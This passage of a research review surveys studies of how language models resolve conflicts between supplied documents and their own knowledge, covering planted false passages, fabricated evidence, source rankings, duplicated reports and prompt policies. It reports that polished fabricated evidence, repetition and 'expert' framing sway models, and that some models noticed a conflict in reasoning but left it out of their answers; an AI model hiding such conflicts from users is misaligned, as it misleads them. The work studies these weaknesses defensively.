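Early experiments often created the contradictory document by swapping a name in a true passage, and models tended to keep their own answers. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the passages caused this. In one example, "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence that still describes the capital of the USA and its Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C., which seems sensible given the rest of the sentence.

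They therefore tested eight models with complete, coherent passages supporting the other answer. To make sure each model's closed-book answers were firm, they showed it its own earlier explanation and dropped the question if its answer changed. When GPT-4 saw two coherent passages against its answer and none for it, its memorization ratio on questions about simple facts was only 8.9%, and ChatGPT's was 3.7%.

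GPT-4 and ChatGPT kept their original answers more often when one passage supported the answer and another opposed it. GPT-4 did so 65% of the time and ChatGPT 43%. Even when two passages opposed GPT-4's answer and one supported it, the model kept that answer about half the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

Their models could also choose "Uncertain", which is the skeptical answer when there is one passage on each side. In a version with one irrelevant passage added, ChatGPT chose it only 2.7% of the time. When the irrelevant passage was all it had, it chose "Uncertain" 72% of the time. So ChatGPT did withhold judgment for lack of evidence, as with the bridge's toll, but hardly ever because the evidence conflicted. (Llama 2 7B rarely chose "Uncertain" in either case, so its low rate says little about its stance.)

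Wu and colleagues then measured how the size of an error in a document affects how often models adopt it. They took 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer, and altered that answer by different amounts. For example, they might change a dose to 1.2 or 10 times the true value. The table shows what six models did when only the document or only the model's prior knowledge was right.

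| Model | Memory right: adopted the document's error | Memory right: kept its answer | Memory right: neither | Document right: adopted its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
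| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

According to the paper's abstract, models gave up correct knowledge over 60% of the time, but this holds only for the two OpenAI models. A model's skeptical refusal to choose would fall under "neither", along with answers that were wrong in some other way, so skeptical answers were probably uncommon.

Models adopted the document's answer less often when it was further from their own answer or when they had been more confident without the document. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of the closed-book answer, the adoption rate was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject. None of the three stances, as defined, accounts for either factor. The closest match to these results is a single-reading model that picks whichever reading seems stronger and usually overrates the document.

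### Newer models and facts they know

The models of 2026 still tend to follow the document. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They used 86 advanced questions on health, psychology and economics, including only those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Each model then saw an article arguing for a wrong answer, and had to choose an option and briefly justify it.

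The models usually chose the article's answer. They did the same on one of two older benchmarks, but less often on the other, FaithEval, perhaps because its false claims are more blatant. Only about a third of the responses told the user that the article conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. GPT-5.4's responses did so most often. For Gemini and the two open-weight models, the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning than in the justification, so some models identified the conflict but left it out of the answer.

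Luo and colleagues also embedded the false texts in realistic requests. In one, the user wanted to update an emergency department's protocol with a text that recommended the wrong procedure for a stab wound to the chest. The models flagged nearly all the least plausible texts but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models, rather than doctors or economists, rated the texts' plausibility, but the pattern is still worrying because users are least likely to catch the plausible errors.

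A single sentence can be enough to change a model's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a false statement, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, directly before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. If the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Many of the questions were obscure, so some of the answers the models gave without the false statement may have been guesses. But on the most popular third of the topics, four of the five models tested still gave the false answer at least 94% of the time.

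*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) reports a result that looks more skeptical. The study supplied facts from Wikidata, a public database, instead of prose, and replaced the facts leading to the answer with false ones. In 267 such cases where Llama 3.1 8B knew the answer, it answered wrongly 20% of the time, answered correctly about 12% of the time, and abstained in the remaining two-thirds. It may have abstained because the altered facts conflicted with what it remembered, or because they fitted badly with the rest of the supplied data.

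### The same conflict in different tasks

The task determines whether a model is wrong to follow the document. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) tested six models on the same conflicts in five tasks. They used a claim only if the model favored it under every rewording of the question and rejected the alternative. They gave the models passages that agreed with the claim, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model's original answer was that boulders carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the plausible contradiction attributed them to the pull of Mars's gravity and the absurd one to a dance party.

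In one task, the model had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. GPT-5.2 got 89.2% right when the passage matched that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and 33.7% when it was a plausible contradiction. Stronger instructions changed the scores but not their order.

Another task instead required GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage. Its memory interfered, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its memory. The model relied too much on the document in the earlier task and too much on memory in this one, so it is hard to call it either gullible or stubborn. The conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage.

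In a further task, models received one passage supporting each answer and had to report both answers. When both passages were plausible, the six models scored between 41 and 61 out of 100. In 37% of the failures, the model gave only the answer that matched its memory. In 23% it gave only the other answer, and in the rest it gave neither. This pattern resembles the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues found in much older models.

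### A bare falsehood and a supported one

A model may reject a false claim and then accept it once someone supplies evidence. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, tested this with MisBelief, a set of 4,800 false claims that distort real news stories. Models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe), first without evidence and then with fabricated evidence of varying quality. These are GPT-5's average ratings:

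| Falsehood | No evidence | Weak evidence | Polished evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 |
| Mixed with accurate details | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.65 |
| Subtle | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |

Weak evidence made almost no difference, and for the harder claims it made GPT-5 slightly more doubtful. Polished evidence moved ratings of the subtle claims by about two points on a scale that spans four, and a single polished item had most of this effect. Extended reasoning didn't help. Qwen-Turbo rated the subtle claims 4.05 with it and 3.36 without it. The evidence also affected advice. When Wan and colleagues asked 800 questions such as whether to get vaccinated, it changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations, often from cautious to riskier.

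A skeptic that remembered a claim as false and then saw evidence for it should rate it near 3, the middle of the scale. GPT-5's ratings of blatant falsehoods averaged close to that, at 2.86, but they varied widely (standard deviation 1.29), so the average probably combines many claims it still rejected with others it had come to accept. Its ratings of the subtle claims were well past the middle, toward acceptance.

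However, a low rating without evidence doesn't show that the model knew the claim was false. The model may only have found the claim unlikely, in which case evidence should change its mind. MisBelief is therefore better evidence that models can't recognize fabricated support than that they abandon firm knowledge.

### Was there a settled belief?

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, developed a way to check what a model knew to begin with. They ask each question 100 times in 20 different wordings and look at how the answers are distributed. Statistical tests then identify the model's leading answer or answers, which gives five possible results:

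- *consistent correct*: one leading answer, which is right;
- *consistent wrong*: one leading answer, which is wrong;
- *conflicting correct*: several leading answers, including the right one;
- *conflicting wrong*: several leading answers, all wrong;
- *absent*: no answer stands out, or most responses are invalid.

Suppose a model is asked the same question 100 times and answers 1931 in 46 runs, 1934 in 47 and 1937 in 7. An experimenter who asked only once might record 1934, supply a document that supports 1931, and count a switch to 1931 as the document overriding memory, even though the model already gave 1931 almost half the time. Entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty, can also miss this kind of split. Xiao and colleagues note that the distributions (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have nearly the same entropy, about 1.37 bits, although only the first has two leading answers.

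One study tested nine models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The models gave consistent answers, right or wrong, more often than conflicting ones. Passages supporting the right answer made the models consistently correct more often in every set. When a model had been consistently wrong, information about the passage's source helped more than a carefully shortened version of the passage. Every passage supported the right answer, so the study doesn't show how easily a false document changes a settled belief.

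*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive on facts that change over time or are in dispute, even though such facts should leave contradictory traces in a model's memory and so might be expected to make it easier to persuade. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when using the number of edits to a Wikidata entry to measure how unsettled a fact was, but mostly asked about stable facts such as who directed a film.

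### A question about the world or about the document?

If the bridge opened in 1934 but Document A gives the date as 1931, the right answer to "When did the bridge open?" depends on whether the user wants the actual date or the document's date, and users often don't say which. A person who states that a director made a film and then asks who directed it might be testing the model's reading comprehension. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, the share of false answers fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. Some of the near-total agreement with false statements may therefore reflect how the models interpreted the question.

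Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, describe a similar problem in which a document says that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "yes" is faithful to the document but wrong about the world. If it answers "no", the answer alone doesn't show whether it noticed the conflict and resolved it or ignored the document. "The document says yes, but that is a common misconception" would be correct whether the question is about the document or the world, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow that answer.

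Even when the question is clearly about the world, a model's score depends on the documents in the test. Pham Van and Tran give one point for a right answer, subtract one for a wrong answer and give zero for an abstention. If a share *π* of the documents is right, a system with a fixed rule for choosing between document and memory has the expected score

*S*(*π*) = *π* · *S*(1) + (1 − *π*) · *S*(0)

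where *S*(1) is its score on right documents and *S*(0) its score on wrong ones. Suppose a system that follows its documents averages 0.7 on right ones and −0.6 on wrong ones, which is typical of their results for one model. Its overall score is then 1.3*π* − 0.6, so it beats a system that always abstains only if more than 46% of the documents are right. A benchmark made up entirely of false documents would rank the two systems the other way round from one made up of true documents.

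A model that grades answers can face the same conflict. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers that were supposed to match a document. One answer repeated its document's advice to use motor oil for toothache and agreed with the answer key that people can treat a toothache at home, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

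## What makes a model side with one source?

The definitions of the stances give all sources equal weight, but readers usually don't. If the engineer's completion certificate (Document A) dates the bridge to 1931 and an anonymous forum post (Document B) dates it to 1934, most people will answer 1931 without calling the year an open question.

Models rank sources in partly sensible ways, but their choices also depend on how often a claim appears, how precise its statistics look and where it is in the prompt.

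### How a ranking removes readings

The procedure for building readings from ranked sources starts with the highest rank and keeps as many of its claims as are consistent with each other. It then adds whatever still fits from each lower rank in turn. If Document A outranks the other two, the procedure starts with "iron" and "1931". The listing rule from Document C fits, but 1934 doesn't, so only the 1931 reading remains.

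Suppose we add a Document D that is as trustworthy as A and gives 1937. A and D both outrank B, which rules out 1934 but leaves two possible readings, one with 1931 and one with 1937.

| Claim | A on top, no Document D: all stances | A and D tied on top: skeptical | A and D tied on top: credulous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | accepts | – | accepts |
| Opened in 1934 | – | – | – |
| Opened in 1937 | – | – | accepts |
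| Listed | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Made of iron | accepts | accepts | accepts |

Only one reading is left, so whatever follows on at least one reading follows on all of them, and the skeptical and credulous answers are the same. "Listed" is no longer a floating conclusion, because it now rests on 1931 alone. When A and D tie, the skeptical and credulous answers differ again.

A model that answers yes to 1931 and no to 1934 could therefore have any of the three stances, combined with a preference for Document A. Formal tests such as ArgGYM avoid this problem by stating the priorities. With ordinary documents, the model has to infer a ranking from clues such as a web address.

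### Governments, newspapers and strangers

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how 13 open-weight models rank sources. They used fictional people, buildings and events so that the models couldn't rely on parametric memory, and made 7,440 pairs of tables that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. The models saw each pair first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. They had to choose one of the two values, and every pair appeared in both orders.

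The measure is how much the named sources change the probability that the model gives to the value in table A:

preference = *P*(A | sources named) − *P*(A | no sources named)

If naming a government agency for table A and a social media user for table B raises that probability from 50% to 70%, the preference for the agency is 20 percentage points.

Overall, the models favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. That seems a sensible default, though it has exceptions. Schuster and colleagues mention an early study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

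In another version, the models could also choose "Can't be answered". When the prompt named no sources, nothing favored either value, so a skeptical model would have chosen this option. OLMo-2 32B gave it a probability of 0.2% and Llama 3.1 8B gave it 1.5%, while Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%, the most of any model. If the models settled the conflict by ranking the sources, naming the sources should have made them less likely to choose this option. The probability fell to 45.8% for Qwen2.5 32B, but rose from 46.2% to 55.9% for Qwen2.5 14B.

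### A dubious source with no rival

A ranking helps only when sources disagree. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) also tested what models do when the only relevant source is untrustworthy. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in styles ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to fan fiction and 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. The prompt told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if they had nothing better.

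| Model | Answered from a lone 4chan document | Missed the right answer when Britannica contradicted 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% |

Ahdritz and Kleiman call the models credulous, and note that all of them could correctly say which sources were better. But even a skeptic in the logical sense accepts a lone document's claim if nothing contradicts it, and drops that claim when the higher-ranked Britannica disagrees. The models behaved roughly like a reasoner that ranks its sources but has no minimum standard for them, although the prompt had asked for one.

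Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made the opposite mistake. Given pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked it to elaborate, it typically explained that the Reuters article was more trustworthy but still didn't choose an answer. A skeptical model that acted on that judgment would have given the answer from Reuters.

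### Knowing which source is better

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models follow the source they recognize as better. In each scenario, two sources supported opposite claims. One source had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. In separate requests, they asked the model to identify the source with the better record and to choose between the claims. They then swapped the two records and left everything else unchanged.

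If the records accurately reflect the sources' reliability and both claims start out equally likely, the odds in favor of the better source are (7/8 × 1/2) to (1/8 × 1/2), or 7 to 1. A model that has to choose should therefore always side with that source, so swapping the records should reverse its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of document order (points) |
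|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

All seven of these models could identify the better source, but only some used that information in their answers. The other six include small models that often couldn't identify the better record. Qwen3.5 27B can use the information. Across all 500 scenarios, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 point to 26 when Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt. It reached 64 when they organized those facts by source and added a rule for weighing them.

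Models also differ in how they respond when told only how reliable a source is. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They then repeated each question with an added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was always wrong. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to X when the sentence gave the source's success rate.

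| Model | "Correct 20% of the time" | "Correct 50% of the time" | "Correct 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4's resistance is not clearly a strength, because the models had no information showing that every switch would lead to a wrong answer. Without the added sentence, they answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly, so a source that really was right 90% of the time would often have been a better guide than their first answer. Qwen3 32B's behavior is harder to defend, since it followed the worst source as often as the best.

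The word "expert" also had a large effect. Pooled over the four models, 41% of initially correct answers switched to a wrong choice when the sentence attributed it to an expert, compared with 12.5% when it attributed the same choice to most people who had seen the question. The models had to reply with a single letter, with extended reasoning turned off where possible, so these rates may not apply to models that reason before answering.

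### Impossible statistics

A source can also gain influence by looking rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Pradhan and Goley had six models read a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same number, such as a company's customer retention rate. One source disagreed with the other three. In some versions, that source gave only its estimate. In others, it also described a sound method and added statistics that were either valid or impossible.

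One impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%, based on 2,400 customers. The margin of error for that sample should be about 1.7 percentage points on either side (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400)), but the reported margin was 0.03.

All six models identified the dissenter's impossible statistics at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone, but the flaw made little difference in the chat. Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate from 0, if it matched the average of the other sources, to 1, if it matched the dissenter. Claude Opus 4.5's average score across three subjects was 0.68 when the dissenter's statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described one impossible interval as "suspicious" but still gave the dissenting analyst "significant weight."

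The evidence is weaker for one of the other subjects, the return on advertising. Even when shown the claim alone, no model spotted its flaw in more than 23% of reviews, so the models may have failed to discount the claim in the chat only because they didn't notice the flaw.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact checks to perform. They conclude that it caused blanket skepticism, because models that lost trust in impossible statistics also lost trust in valid ones. But Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 lost more trust in the impossible statistics. Opus 4.5's score fell by 0.39 for impossible statistics and 0.18 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's fell by 0.22 and 0.04. For two of the other models, the checklist raised trust in both kinds.

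### Two copies are not two witnesses

Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, both years are equally likely at first, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. A report giving 1931 as the year then multiplies the odds for 1931 by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

- One report of 1931 gives odds of 1.86 to 1, a probability of 65%.
- Three independent reports give 1.86³, or about 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86%.
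- One report and two copies of it still give 65%. A copy repeats the original whether the original is right or wrong, so it multiplies the odds by 1.

Document B, an independent report with the same reliability, gives the year as 1934. The odds of 1931 against 1934 are then 1.86/1.86, or even, because the two copies of the first report add no evidence. A reasoner that treats the copies as independent reports gets 1.86³/1.86, or 3.4 to 1, and becomes 78% confident in 1931. This mistake, called *double counting*, could make a model take a side when it would otherwise withhold judgment.

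Schuster and colleagues found that repeated text swayed all 13 models far more than the number of people who agreed. When a prompt contained one table from a government agency and one from a social media user, the models leaned toward the agency. When the user's table appeared twice, they preferred the user's version, even though both copies came from the same account. Two tables from two different accounts had about the same effect. But when a single table named both accounts in its heading, the models stayed with the agency.

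Some models are more likely to accept a claim when several outlets carry the same report. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy from another outlet. They then asked four models to judge claims about invented people, including 80 false ones. Given three identical reports from different outlets, Llama 3.2 3B accepted 71% of the false claims, up from 6% with one report, and Microsoft's phi4 accepted 90%, up from 21%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be chance. The models couldn't have known that the claims were false, and they accepted true ones about equally often, so the increases are more informative than the final rates.

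Some prompts added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The note barely changed the acceptance rates of Llama 3.2 and phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 76% to zero. That drop was too large, because three copies of a report provide only as much evidence as one. The rate should have returned to 64%, the model's rate for a single report. Instead, the model called 90% of the claims false. When Metales and colleagues allowed "Unsure" as an answer, Gemini chose it for every claim with the note, which is easier to defend.

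Shared origins can be harder to see than reprints. A clinical trial often leads to several papers that analyze the same patients in different ways. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, showed GPT-5.5 a paper from a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, followed by a later analysis of that trial and a paper from an independent trial. When asked which of the two was independent, the model answered correctly in all ten attempts. But when it assessed the drug with the later analysis added, it marked that analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. It made the same error on two other drug topics. On two further topics, where the error had occurred in four attempts out of five, telling the model to group papers by trial eliminated it. The evidence is thin, covering only five topics, but it resembles the gap in how models use a source's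 record.

### When reports share a source but aren't copies

Two journalists who interview the same engineer give only partly independent reports, since one might mishear the date while the other gets it right. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. They assumed that each report is right 65% of the time and varied *δ*, the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source.

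| *δ* | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 65% |

Another test used 2,976 scenarios, each with two sources that gave three reports apiece. The prompt stated how reliable the sources were and how correlated the reports were, so every scenario had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 missed that answer by more than 0.001 in only two scenarios, and GPT-6.1 Sol in one. Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted dependent reports, giving three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones. Two older open-weight models gave them the weight of 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed too close to the starting probability, whatever the reports were.

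Shao and colleagues also told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is correct when the reports are fully dependent, and it cut Haiku's mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.001. But when reports from the same source erred independently, the instruction made the models ignore useful evidence and raised Opus's error from nearly zero to 0.044. Telling a model to count each source once therefore helps if the model double counts, but makes it less accurate if it already weighs the reports correctly, unless the reports are copies. Real documents rarely state how correlated their sources are. When the prompt described the dependence only in words, Opus and Sol matched the exact answer far less often, though they no longer had enough information to calculate it.

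### Document order and confidence

Document order is a worse reason to choose a source than any of these, because it usually carries no information about which source is right. In Han and colleagues' test with health documents, reversing the order changed some answers. Zhang and colleagues separated the order of reports in the prompt from the order of the events they describe, since a later observation can be a good reason to update. For Qwen3.5 27B, prompt order changed the choice by 44 points, while the sources' records changed it by less than one. The effect of prompt order was almost as large for InternVL3.5 14B but in the opposite direction, so no single arrangement would suit every model. GPT-6 Sol was practically unaffected by prompt order but responded almost completely to the timing of events.

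These order effects are fragile. In a rerun with Qwen3.5 27B, adding irrelevant text of the same length as the restated facts reduced the effect from 42 points to 16.

A model could still signal a conflict by lowering its confidence. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested this in *From Evidence to Belief* with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are old models by now. They gave each model a question with a helpful passage, then added negated versions of half the passage's sentences. On science questions, GPT-4o's average stated confidence was 92.5% with no passage and 98.6% with the helpful one. Adding the negated sentences lowered it by less than one point, to 97.7%.

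The model's accuracy also barely fell, from 91.5% to 90.5%, so it wasn't necessarily overconfident. It may have used parametric memory to tell the true sentences from the negated ones. But a user who saw only its stated confidence couldn't have known that the passage contradicted itself.

### One stance, different scores

A model that ranks sources can settle a conflict by siding with the better one, so its scores depend on which sources the tester chooses. Suppose a skeptical model and a credulous model both rank sources correctly, and both are tested on 100 pairs of contested claims. The sources are equally good in 60 pairs, and one is clearly better in the other 40. The skeptical model accepts neither claim in the equal pairs, the credulous model accepts both, and each accepts exactly one claim in the unequal pairs. If the tester instead uses 10 equal pairs and 90 unequal ones, both models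 accept exactly one claim in 90% of pairs and look like single-reading models, although their stances haven't changed.

A test that asks only one question per conflict can make the same model look skeptical if it asks about a forum's claims and credulous if it asks about an encyclopedia's. A tester can check for this by swapping the names of the sources, as Zhang and colleagues swapped their records, and by calculating the "both", "exactly one" and "neither" rates separately for equal and unequal sources. The equal pairs are the ones that distinguish the stances, provided that neither claim appears more often than the other and that the tester runs each pair in both orders.

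## Can prompting change the stance?

The easiest way to change how a model handles conflicting evidence is to tell it what to do in the prompt. Developers' instructions, such as "answer only from the documents", do change models' answers, but most affect which source the model prefers or how it words its answer. They don't specify what it should accept when two equally good sources disagree.

### Four common instructions

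| Instruction | What an obedient model does with the bridge's opening year | Stance required |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the documents | Ignores the year it remembers, but gets no help if Documents A and B disagree | None |
| Trust your own knowledge | Gives the year it remembers | None |
| Disclose disagreement | Mentions both years, and may still choose one | None |
| Abstain if unsure | Gives no year if it is unsure | Closest to skeptical |

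The first two instructions rank the sources. If the ranking leaves only one reading, a model gives the same answers under all three stances. Disclosure is compatible with every stance.

The instruction "Abstain if unsure" produces skeptical answers only if the model is unsure whenever its sources conflict. If two sources give different years and the model is confident in 1931, it can follow the instruction and still answer 1931.

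None of the four includes the skeptical rule. For the bridge, the rule might read: "Say yes if the claim follows on every consistent reading of the documents, no if its denial does, and otherwise say that the documents don't settle it." ArgGYM's prompts name such standards, but its problems consist of symbols. For ordinary documents, a prompt that Liu and colleagues tested with their ConflictScore metric comes fairly close to the rule, telling the model to avoid definitive claims unless the sources agree.

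That still differs from the skeptic's rule. Only Document A mentions iron and no document says the bridge is listed, so a model that took the wording literally might decline to assert either claim, while a skeptic would accept both.

### Strict and soft source policies

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much an instruction to trust one source can change the answers of 15 systems. They edited one statement in each question's supporting passage so that it supported a wrong answer. A "strict" prompt told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they seemed mistaken. A "soft" prompt told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

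Their main measure, the misleading rate, is how often a model switched to the planted answer on questions it had answered correctly without documents. The table shows this rate for five of the systems on one set of trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement within the passage.

| System | Strict | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% | 10.0 |
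| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% | 12.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.3% | 7.5% | 14.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 26.0% | 12.3 |
| Search-R1 (a search agent) | 49.6% | 41.3% | 8.3 |

The strict prompt produced a higher rate for every system on all three sets of trivia and general-knowledge questions, with an average difference of 10.9 to 13.5 points. The size of the difference is more informative than its direction, which is unsurprising because the prompts asked for different things. A model that followed the strict prompt perfectly would have given the planted answer nearly every time, unless another passage supported the right one. Most systems in the table kept their own answer far more often than such a model would.

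In a separate test with 500 questions, the strict prompt made two 8-billion-parameter models adopt the planted answer more often, by 14.0 and 9.7 points. It also didn't clearly help the models find the right answer when they had originally been wrong and the documents were right.

Both prompts required a single short answer, so the model couldn't give a skeptical reply. The experiment shows that an instruction can change which reading a model chooses, but it can't show whether the model would decline to choose.

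### Abstaining when evidence is missing or misleading

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested the instruction to abstain on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, giving them five passages per question. In one condition, none of the passages contained the answer. In another, one passage supported a wrong answer and the other four contained no answer. For example, he replaced Tami Lynn's name with Anne Archer's in a passage about who sang a song.

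When told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, no model answered more than 1% of the questions whose answer was missing, on either dataset. With the misleading passage, models given the same prompt answered 41.6% of questions on average. The table compares this prompt with four other policies.

| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with good passages |
|---|---|---|
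| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer differs from memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

Setiawan counts every answer in the middle column as a failure. But no document contradicted the misleading passage, and the prompts told the models to answer only from the documents, so even a skeptical model following that instruction would have accepted the planted answer. The result shows that a prompt about missing information doesn't protect against false information, but it leaves open what the same prompt would do when documents contradict each other.

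The fourth policy is closer to the skeptical rule than any of the prompts. It treats the model's memory as a second source by asking the question twice, with and without the passages, and abstains if the two answers conflict. If the model's confidence without the passages is below 50 out of 100, the policy ignores the answer from memory.

With good passages, the policy withheld about half of the answers that the models got right under the ordinary abstention prompt. One reason is that it compares the words of the two answers, so different phrasings of the same answer can look like a conflict. Another is that the models' answers from memory were usually wrong, so they could conflict with correct answers from the passages. Without passages, the models correctly answered only 12% of the questions used in the misleading condition.

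The last policy uses a second model to check whether any passage contradicts the remembered answer. It withheld fewer correct answers (31%), but could not help when the remembered answer was wrong and matched the misleading passage.

### Asking for balance

Liu and colleagues tested prompts on documents that contradict each other. They chose 100 contentious topics and had three models write a three-paragraph report on each. A plain prompt didn't mention conflict. A "balanced" prompt asked the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. A "super-balanced" prompt added detailed rules, including rules to avoid definitive claims and to attribute information to its source.

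The table shows the average share of claims in a report that some documents supported and others contradicted. Lower is better.

| Model | Plain | Balanced | Super-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

The largest improvement was less than two percentage points, and Qwen3-32B scored worse with the most detailed prompt than with the plain one. With only 100 reports per prompt, some of these differences could be due to chance.

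The scores may also understate how well the prompts worked, because ConflictScore can penalize a report for attributing claims to their sources. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the weak results. Reading the reports, or rescoring them with attributed claims kept whole, would show whether the prompts or the metric failed. An instruction to mention conflicts did seem to help in Assefa and Cho's experiment, which counted disclosures directly.

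### Asking for doubt

In a few diagnostic runs, Assefa and Cho told the model to "be skeptical of every claim". Taken literally, this instruction requires more doubt than the skeptical stance, in which the model accepts uncontested claims.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, show what can happen when a prompt asks for general doubt. They took 203 questions about the results of real medical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Nine models had to say whether the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or choose "Uncertain".

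A prompt that encouraged skeptical reasoning made the models choose "Uncertain" more often. But under that prompt, no model's average rate was as much as 13 percentage points higher for the altered trials than for the originals. The added doubt barely distinguished a trial of a bowling ball from a trial of a real drug. (For the invented words this is reasonable, since "blirbex" might be the name of a new drug.)

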